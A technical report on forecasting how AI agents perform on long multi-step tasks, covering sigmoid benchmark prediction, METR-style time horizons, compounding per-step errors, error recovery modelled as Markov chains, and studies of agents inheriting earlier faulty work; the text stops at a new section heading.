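# Predicting how AI agents will perform on long tasks, and why it is harder than predicting a single benchmark score

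## What is being forecast, and how single-benchmark scores are predicted

Forecasting how AI agents will perform on long tasks means estimating, before testing, how often a system built around a language model will finish a task that takes many steps. These forecasts are useful because many leading AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on their models' measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Predicting a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is an older and easier problem. Researchers can do it fairly well, and most attempts to forecast performance on long tasks start from their methods.

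Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, used both very short and very long test items. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script. A person answers it in about three seconds. It is one of 66 one-step items, so a model that completes the set produces 66 results. Another item, which takes a skilled person eight hours, is to speed up a Python program for backtesting trades by writing custom code for a graphics processor. The target is thirty times the original speed, with no change in what the program does. An agent has to read the program, find the slow parts, write and compile new code, test it, and repair whatever it broke. A grading script then checks the final product and marks the attempt as a pass or a fail, so the eight-hour task yields one result, just as the three-second question does.

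In this report, an *agent* is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps through tools, such as a command line or a file editor, together with the software that runs it. That software, called the *scaffold* or sometimes the harness, supplies the tools, prompts, memory and retries. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instructions to the final state. METR launches six runs for each task, with a limit on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), according to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A *stage* is a part of a task whose completion someone can check separately. In the trading example, new code that compiles would be one stage, and new code that still produces the right numbers would be another. *Human time*, the measure of a task's length, is how long a skilled person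 needs to complete it.

Human time is how long a task takes a person, so an agent may take far less than eight hours on an eight-hour job. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Four different forecasts

A question such as "how will agents do on long tasks?" covers at least four forecasts, which call for different evidence.

| Forecast | What stays the same | What changes |
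|---|---|---|
| A future model on the same benchmark | The tasks and the scoring | The model |
| The same agent on longer tasks | The agent | The human time of the tasks |
| The same agent on a new task | The agent, and perhaps the human time | The particular task |
| The same run given more time | The agent and the task | The limit on time or tokens |

A forecaster predicting a future model's score on a benchmark can use earlier models' scores on the same tasks. The main assumption is that the pattern in those scores will hold for one more generation of models.

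Predicting how the same agent will perform on longer tasks is riskier, because there may be no results for tasks of that length. The forecaster has to assume how difficulty grows with length, and length has to refer to one connected piece of work. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

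An agent's result on a new task is also hard to predict because its success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, performed on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing only that this agent succeeds about half the time at that length is therefore very little help in predicting its chances on the next task, which might well be one it always completes or one it never does.

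Giving an agent more time on a task will help if it was close to finishing when it reached the limit, but may only use more tokens if it went wrong in the first ten minutes. Results on longer tasks aren't enough to predict whether extra time will help. It would help to have a record of when successful runs finish and what the agent was doing when unsuccessful runs stopped.

### From ability to score

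Researchers have had the most success with a future model on the same benchmark, above all when the benchmark consists of questions with one answer each. The usual tool is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

Here y is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and x is some measure of how capable the model is. The number a sets how steeply the score rises, and b sets where the rise happens, with the score reaching one half at x = −b/a. The curve is S-shaped because extra ability adds points only when the questions are neither far too hard nor far too easy. Weak and middling models both score near zero on a test that is far too hard, and good and excellent models both score near 100% on one that is far too easy. Real benchmarks differ a little from this curve at the ends, since guessing earns 25% on questions with four options and faulty questions can keep even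 a perfect model below 100%.

The oldest choice for x is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, on a logarithmic scale. In the standard early reference, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted curves from compute to score across several families of models and found that scores averaged over many tasks were easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Part of the reason is that sampling noise shrinks as the number of questions grows. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of N independent questions correctly, its score will typically differ from 50% by √(0.25/N), which is about 1.6 percentage points for a thousand questions and about 16 for ten. Averaging over tasks also partly cancels out their individual quirks.

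Compute is an imperfect measure of ability because two developers can use the same amount and produce models of different quality. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this problem by deriving a measure of ability from the benchmark scores themselves. They collected the scores of 77 models on benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming and other areas. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. This sum, the first principal component, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three components together accounted for about 97%.

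The first component is close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks. It is the standard example of a *general-ability score*, one number that summarises a model's results on many tests. Within each family of models, it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit), but families differed in how much ability they gained from a given amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues could therefore predict a model's score on another benchmark in two steps. The first step estimates general ability from compute, using a separate line for each family. The second estimates the benchmark score from general ability, using a sigmoid that all families share. They also applied this method to agent benchmarks.

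Another way to get such a number is to use Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one, calculates these ratings from visitors' choices. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) also used them when backtesting one-step and two-step routes on older models. An Elo rating has no ceiling, whereas a principal component stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum on the underlying tests. However, an Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of models it came from.

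Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, on one scale. In their formula the score is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On their scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97, and GPT-5 at its high setting 2.65. Take an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3. The formula gives GPT-4 an expected score of 23%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48% and GPT-5 88%. No two models need to have taken the same tests for this to work, provided the tests overlap enough to chain them together. The research organisation Epoch AI applies the approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and it publishes a curve for each benchmark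 that turns an index value back into an expected score.

One number can predict this much only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Even benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated at 0.68. This tendency explains most of the variation in scores, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the much smaller remainder "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

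Several features of question-and-answer benchmarks make their scores easier to predict. Each benchmark has many items, so luck on any one item hardly affects the score. Each item requires a single answer that a script can mark and that doesn't depend on a chain of earlier actions. There are also published results for dozens or hundreds of models, so a forecaster can fit a curve to some of them and test it on the rest.

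### How well it works, and where it does not

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible scores, and built a program called BenchPress to estimate the rest. Predictions were best with two factors per model, a general one and a smaller one that separates kinds of task. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error on the hidden half was 4.6 points.

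BenchPress was also tested on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release plus some of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement comes from counting the revealed scores as perfect predictions. For a model with 21 known scores, revealing ten sets nearly half of the errors to zero. BenchPress needs at least some real results from a model, so it is useful for deciding which tests to skip on an existing model but less useful for a model that nobody has trained yet.

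Compute is still the natural starting point for predicting the scores of models that do not exist yet. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of training compute, after any further training they choose to do. They fitted a sigmoid curve to the 98th percentile of scores in one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard competition mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve because developers were improving their models' mathematical ability without using more compute.

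That is decent evidence of stability over short extrapolations. The test periods lasted only about three months, and the checks covered only levels of compute that already appeared in the earlier data. A flat line that ignored compute had an average calibration error of 3.6 points on the later models, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. Including compute improved the predictions, but a good part of their accuracy came from how little changes in three months.

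Scores on individual tasks can be hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores followed a simple trend as the models' pretraining loss (their error in predicting the next piece of text) fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed such a trend. On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. The trend also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, though both groups had trained models on the same text. One group used models of at most a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the result is mainly a warning about extrapolating from small experiments.

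Predictions seem to improve when training conditions are more tightly controlled. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. With a fixed ratio of training text to model size, accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in compute. A more flexible curve also helps. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), logistic curves had an average error of 3.56 points over 66 tasks, compared with 1.99 for a neural network trained on other models' training histories. This is consistent with the findings of Lourie and colleagues, since some tasks plateau or get worse with scale and no single S-curve can fit them all.

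Developers' priorities are another source of error, because a single number for a model's ability can't account for a company that trained especially hard for coding. The formula of Ho and colleagues did well on benchmarks with plenty of data (an average R² of 0.81 where there were more than 40 scores), but it did poorly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. There it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests work with images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short.

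Extrapolation is also unreliable from the flat lower part of the curve, where a small difference in score can change the forecast a lot. Suppose a model gets 1 question right out of 100, and a model one unit of x further along gets 2. The sigmoid through those two points reaches 50% after another 5.5 units. If one lucky guess had given the second model 3 right answers, the curve would reach 50% after another 3.1 units. Ho and colleagues, who cite Owen for the same point, suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all the scores on them are in this region. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes adding hints of varying strength to the questions so that small models get some right, fitting one sigmoid to compute and hint level together, and using it to predict how larger models will do without hints.

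### The time horizon

The usual measure of agents on long tasks has the same S-shape with a different quantity on the horizontal axis. Take one agent, give it many tasks of different human time t, and plot its probability of success against t. The result is the agent's *success curve*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it precisely as the average probability of success over tasks of human time t, for tasks drawn from some stated pool. The *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen level, which is 50% unless another is named. The logistic version of the curve is

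S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness (not the b of the benchmark formula above). At t = h the fraction t/h equals 1, so S is one half whatever the value of b. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a sigmoid of β(log h − log t). With natural logarithms b is simply β; METR's fits use base-2 logarithms, and then b = β/ln 2.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer agents far outperform. They also found that the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and solving S(t) = 0.8 for those ratios gives a b between roughly 0.8 and 1. For an eight-hour task, such as the trading program, t/h is 480/110, or about 4.4, so the curve gives o3 a 19% chance of success with b = 1 and 24% with b = 0.8. This is an average over eight-hour tasks like those in METR's collection.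 The chance on the trading program itself could be close to zero or close to one.

The formula also assumes that difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks of a few minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

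## How small error rates multiply over many steps

The simplest explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks is that every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a task requires n steps, such as commands or file edits, and an agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so one result doesn't change the odds of the next, and that a single error ruins the run. The probability of success is then p multiplied by itself n times:

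P = p^n

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that has to make four separate repairs to a program and succeeds at each with 80% probability. It makes all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4), even though no repair has become harder. They treat the general formula p^n, where p is the success rate per step and n is the number of steps, as an "auditable null model", a baseline to compare results with and not a description of how agents behave.

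The same formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success level s. If H is that number of steps, then p^H = s. Taking logarithms turns this into H ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps and an 80% chance of finishing one of about 22 steps.

### What this does to a forecast

Since ln(P) = n ln(p), a small relative error in p becomes a relative error about n times as large in P. The table shows the probability of success for a few values.

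| Step accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 86% | 22% | under 0.1% | 46 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

If a forecaster predicts a step accuracy of 99% and is right to within half a point, the agent's chance of finishing a 100-step task could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. An error of half a point would be excellent for an ordinary benchmark score, and BenchPress was typically off by more than that even with ten of a new model's scores already known. Errors are probably smaller for scores close to 100%, but a forecaster who expected 97% when the truth was 99% would predict 5% success on the 100-step task instead of 37%.

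Measuring step accuracy directly is also a lot of work. Estimating an accuracy near 99% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 independent steps. Someone has to mark each one, and in real work many steps, such as opening a file to look at it, are neither right nor wrong.

The range is widest, and forecasts are least reliable, at intermediate lengths where the agent makes about one error per run on average. With ten steps the agent will probably succeed at any of these accuracies, and with a thousand it will almost certainly fail unless its accuracy is well above 99.5%.

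### Gains that a short test barely shows

People usually cite the formula as a reason for pessimism. Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that the same arithmetic also gives reason for optimism.

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69/(1 − p) steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length. Going from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to the score on a test of short questions. With a thousand questions, that gain is hard to distinguish from luck, and a few faulty questions could hide it completely. On long tasks, the same improvement raises the length the agent can complete half the time from about 69 steps to 138.

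A fixed gain in per-step accuracy also adds more steps to the tasks an agent can complete when the agent is closer to perfect. An extra tenth of a percentage point adds about 8 steps at 99% accuracy, but about 350 at 99.8%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress on short tests can slow down while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially. An agent starting at 99% doubles the length of the tasks it can complete three times by gaining half a point, then a quarter of a point, then an eighth. A forecaster who saw only the short-test scores would think progress had nearly stopped.

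### An experiment with equal steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how task length alone affects models' performance, using a task made of identical, easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one or more of these words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. Because the model was given all the knowledge it needed and had no planning to do, any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

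In the first experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, this would have taken 69 turns. A 50% chance of no mistakes after 15 turns implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per step, so the model's accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

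The researchers confirmed this by scoring each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell over time. The models did not have this problem when they only looked up values or only added two numbers, so the difficulty seems to come from doing both while keeping track of a total.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length does some harm. This harm shrank as models grew, and the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost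 perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean. But the more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made, including the larger ones. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Hiding old turns helped the models that do not reason, but this only works when the task doesn't depend on those turns. The assumption of a constant p is therefore much safer for some models than for others, at least on this task.

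A second experiment measured the longest list of words that reasoning models could add up correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If p^n holds, GPT-5 had a step accuracy of about 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length, and ordinary benchmarks are too small to detect it. The figures are rough because the researchers ran each of these models only 20 to 50 times. They also describe success on this task as necessary but not sufficient for success on real tasks, which offer more choices and often have more than one right path.

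### Unequal steps

Real tasks mix easy steps with hard ones. Multiplying still works if each step has its own probability of success, so a step with a 90% chance followed by one with an 80% chance gives 72% overall. But the average step accuracy is no longer enough to make a forecast. In a 100-step task, an agent might get 99 of the steps right 99.9% of the time and the remaining step right half the time. The average accuracy is 99.4%, and raising that to the 100th power gives a 55% chance of success, but the true chance is 45%. A forecast based on a short test that left out the hard step would be 90%.

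Differences between tasks have the opposite effect, raising the success rate above what the formula predicts. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts 37% success, but the agent will finish 57% of the tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same kind of mixture can make a constant failure rate per minute of human time appear to fall as tasks get longer.

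The number of steps is also uncertain. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record is often a result of errors as well as a cause of them. Peng and colleagues add that one command may change hundreds of files, while finding a bug may take many turns. A forecaster who estimates the number of steps from the records of earlier agents may be counting those agents' mistakes as required steps.

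### Errors that come in clusters

The assumption that errors are independent fails badly in records of real agents. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. Every step in the software engineering and computer-use runs was labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

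This clustering increases the share of runs with no errors. With the software figures, about 5% of all steps are wrong on average. If those errors were independent, about a quarter of 28-step runs (the average length on the software benchmark) would be flawless. With clustering, the share is closer to 43%, because a few bad runs contain most of the errors. A forecaster who calculates p^n from an agent's overall error rate would therefore greatly underestimate the share of flawless runs.

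These figures do not prove that one mistake causes the next, because an agent will make more errors throughout a harder task, and that alone would make errors cluster in the pooled data. The evidence for a causal effect comes from experiments like that of Sinha and colleagues, who chose which errors to put in the history.

### Errors that the agent repairs

The least realistic assumption is that one error ruins the run. Programmers fix most of their mistakes, and agents can do the same when a test fails or a command returns an error message. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors before they do any damage. Only 0.2% of steps then cause a lasting problem, and the probability of finishing 100 steps is 0.998^100, or about 82%, compared with 37% without repairs.

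The forecaster now has to estimate both the error rate per step and the share of errors the agent repairs, and the two matter equally. With errors on 1% of steps, an agent succeeds over 100 steps 67% of the time when it repairs 60% of its errors, and 90% of the time when it repairs 90%. A short test of independent questions measures only the error rate.

Measured repair rates vary widely. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later repaired only 19% of its erroneous steps on two tests of conversations with tool use. Another language model judged which steps were errors. At that repair rate, the chance of success in the 100-step example is 44%, hardly better than with no repairs.

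In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that made a mistake still solved the task 30.5% of the time. The rate was 72% in software engineering and only 19% in computer use, although the software agents usually failed to notice their own mistakes. They attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test exposes an error the agent missed. In the 100-step example, 37% of runs have no error. Adding the remaining runs that recover gives a success rate of 82% with the software recovery rate and 49% with the computer-use rate, for the same step accuracy. A forecaster would need to know what feedback the task provides before choosing between these estimates.

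Repairs may also partly explain why GPT-5.5 completed 73% of the 20-part chains in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), compared with the 35% predicted by assuming that the parts were independent, though the grading did not recheck every intermediate part. The formula also errs in the other direction by missing some failures. About 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined went wrong gradually, without a single decisive mistake.

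### Errors and repairs as a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* can represent both errors and repairs. It treats a run as being in one of several states, with a fixed probability for each move between them. Wang and colleagues use three states: clean, contaminated by an error that the agent could still repair, and permanently failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability f, or stays contaminated.

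With q = 1%, r = 20% and f = 5%, an average of 990 out of 1,000 runs are clean after one step and 10 are contaminated. During the second step, the agent repairs two of those ten, and about ten clean runs pick up a new error. This leaves an average of about 982 clean runs, 17 contaminated and 0.5 failed. After 100 steps, about 798 runs are clean, 32 are contaminated and 170 have failed. Repair is four times as likely as failure, so the agent eventually repairs 80% of its errors, as in the earlier example, and the result is close to the 82% found there. If r is zero, the share of clean runs after n steps is (1 − q)^n, which is the original formula.

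Wang and colleagues consider a harsher case, with q = 3% and f = 5%. Raising r from zero to 25% increases the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. They chose the numbers for illustration, but the example shows how two agents with the same error rate could have very different chances of getting through a long run without failing.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose estimating such a chain from records of an agent's runs. Their program sorts the steps into working states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, according to features like the type of tool and any error code. It then counts how often runs move from each state to each other state, to success or to failure. Success and failure are *absorbing* states, meaning that a run stops when it reaches them. The probability of reaching success within d steps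 is

R(d) = v (I − Q^d)(I − Q)^(−1) w

where Q is the table of probabilities of moving between working states, I is the identity matrix, v marks the state in which runs start, and w lists the probability of moving straight to success from each working state. The matrix (I − Q)^(−1) gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends. With a single working state, a 5% chance of success at each step and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 59% success within 20 steps and 83% if the run has no limit. This makes the chain suitable for forecasting what extra time would do for an agent, a question that p^n cannot address because it takes the number of steps as given.

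The method still assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there. Tran-Truong and Le include two checks, one that compares the predicted timing of successes with the observed timing and one that tests whether a chain that remembers two states fits better. They recommend discarding the forecast if either check fails. When they simulated runs that depended on the last two states, the timing check flagged none of the 15 sets and the memory check flagged all of them.

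On held-out data from seven simulated agents, the predicted success curves stayed within 5.3 points of the observed ones. But Tran-Truong and Le generated those data from a Markov chain, so the test shows that the program can recover such a chain when one exists. They have not yet tested the program on raw records from real agents.

A chain may be harder to fit to real records because contamination from an earlier error is often invisible. Wang and colleagues had Claude trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure showed a median of another 67% of the run later. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct in 84% of failed software and computer-use runs. A chain built from visible actions would probably treat many of these runs as clean until the end, and so overestimate their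 chances of success.

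## When earlier steps make later steps harder

An agent's success rate can fall on longer tasks for three reasons. A longer task gives the agent more chances to fail, even if no stage is harder. It may also contain harder stages, such as a design decision that would never come up in a ten-minute task. And the agent's own earlier work can make later stages harder, by leaving faulty code behind or by filling the conversation with old output.

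A forecaster needs to know which of these explanations applies. If longer tasks only add more chances to fail, testing the stages separately is enough. If they contain harder stages, the short tests must include them. If earlier work causes the failures, no test that starts from a fresh state will reveal the problem. Peng and colleagues suggest a control for each explanation.

| Reason for lower success | Control that isolates it |
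|---|---|
| More chances to fail | Measure the agent on each stage separately and multiply the success rates |
| Harder stages | Compare long and short tasks whose stages are equally hard for this agent |
| Effects of earlier work | Compare runs that keep their history with runs whose history someone has reset, shortened or repaired |

Without such controls, a falling success rate is hard to interpret. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gradually lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, either by inserting extra steps or by joining several tasks together. It collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success held up fairly well for the first few additions and then dropped sharply. If every subtask had the same, independent chance of success, the first addition would have caused the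 largest drop, so something else was probably happening. But the researchers did not measure the added subtasks separately, so those subtasks may have been harder.

They also had a language model sort the failures into seven types. About 72.5% were problems that arise during the run: misread instructions, planning errors, trouble with the environment, and early mistakes that later steps built on. The other 27.5% were memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. These labels are useful for deciding what to fix, but they are weak evidence about causes, because one run can have several types of failure and the model assigned the labels after seeing the whole run. The researchers checked the model's labels against one person's on just 40 runs. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), though two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

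### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a more direct test. A researcher divides a task into stages and saves a *checkpoint* before each one, a state in which all the earlier stages are already correct. The agent attempts each stage from its checkpoint many times, which gives a success rate q for that stage. Multiplying these rates gives the expected success rate on the whole task:

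P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The same agent then attempts the whole task from the beginning, with the same model, scaffold and rules. The *horizon residual* compares the two results:

horizon residual = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

A residual of zero means the stage tests correctly predicted the success rate on full runs. The residual is positive if the agent did worse than predicted and negative if it did better. In the example of four repairs at 80% each, the predicted success rate for all four is 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, about a quarter of the predicted rate, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4.

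The residual can also be split by stage to show where the shortfall appears. If r is the success rate on a stage in full runs that have completed every earlier stage, the residual is the sum of ln(q/r) over all stages. Peng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which correspond to r values of about 65%, 49%, 44% and 72%. The third repair has the largest drop, although the first may have caused it.

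With several tasks, the researcher has to multiply the rates within each task before averaging. Averaging first would hide the differences between easy and hard tasks and make the expected success rate too low.

Estimating a residual takes many full runs. With 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 at the whole task, the estimate of 1.4 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3, based on Peng and colleagues' approximate formula for the error. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the full runs, because only five of them succeeded.

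### Bugs fixed one after another

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, came close to running this comparison. They collected 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly every chain has three bugs, for a total of 304, and the bugs in each chain involve overlapping code. Agents using seven models attempted each bug under two conditions. In one, the code already contained the developers' correct fixes for all the earlier bugs in the chain. In the other, the agent worked through the chain in order, and its own earlier changes stayed in the code. Each bug began with a new conversation, so only the code carried over.

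Average accuracy per bug was 58.9% when agents started from correct code and 36.5% when they fixed the bugs in sequence. Later bugs were slightly easier when agents started from correct code, so the difficulty of the bugs cannot explain the gap. Starting from correct code, GPT-5.5 solved 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs. In sequence, it solved 63%, 41% and 28%.

With one version of the scaffold, agents failed 663 times on the second or third bug in a sequence. The same agents solved 318 of those bugs when they started from a correct state, and Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 failures to damage from earlier work. Some were probably chance, since an agent that solves a bug 60% of the time will often fail one attempt and pass the next. The decline in success at later positions in the sequence is better evidence that earlier work makes later bugs harder to solve.

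The effect is much smaller for whole chains. Agents solved every bug in a chain 20.0% of the time when they started each bug from a correct state, and 17.0% of the time when they worked through the bugs in sequence. Because the attempts from correct states were separate, 20.0% is roughly what Peng and colleagues would call the expected success rate, which makes the residual about ln(20/17), or 0.16. The residual is probably not zero, because 17 of the 21 combinations of model and scaffold did worse in sequence and only two did better, but it is much smaller than the 1.4 in the imaginary example.

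Accuracy per bug fell by 38%, but success on whole chains fell by only 15%, because a single missed bug is enough to fail a chain. If a faulty first fix ruins the agent's chances on the second and third bugs, accuracy per bug drops a lot, but the chain had already failed at the first bug. The horizon residual reflects only harm that occurs while every stage so far has succeeded.

Even the gap in accuracy per bug may be larger than on ordinary chains. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had solved more than half of the bugs from correct states. Bugs too hard to solve from any starting point would have shown no gap. The correct states also included the developers' tests for earlier bugs, which may have helped the agents.

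### Does working code cause trouble too?

An agent's code might pass all its tests but be so badly organised that the next change is harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. Across 1,996 pairs, they completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points.

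Most of this gap came from code that was already broken. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9% of attempts from those starting points ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and did not already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better than when they started from the developers' code, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

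This fits the small residual in ChainSWE. Working code written by an agent seems about as good a starting point as the developers' code, at least for the next one or two changes. However, the changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, and bad design might take longer to cause trouble.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used larger changes and newer models. Ten agents built 73 software features in 2 to 10 stages each, without being told whether earlier stages had passed. They completed the new work in a stage 70.2% of the time if the previous stage had passed and 22.6% if it had failed. Some of this difference must come from hard features, on which agents would fail several stages anyway. But the agents also never noticed the earlier error in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure.

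The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of whole features. A feature has 3.6 stages on average, and multiplying the first-stage pass rate over that many stages gives about 52% (0.836^3.6), close to the actual completion rate. This is only a rough check, since features vary in length and the final result depends on a separate set of tests.

Starting from someone else's failed work can be much harder than starting from scratch. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave agents projects that another agent had left unfinished. The agents got 14.4% to 47.7% of the failing tests to pass, compared with 72.8% to 88.4% of those tests when the same agents started the same tasks from scratch. They seldom questioned the inherited work. In samples of 30 failed attempts, three of the agents identified and tried to repair the earlier defect at most twice each, while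 another did so 11 times.

### When the score gives partial credit

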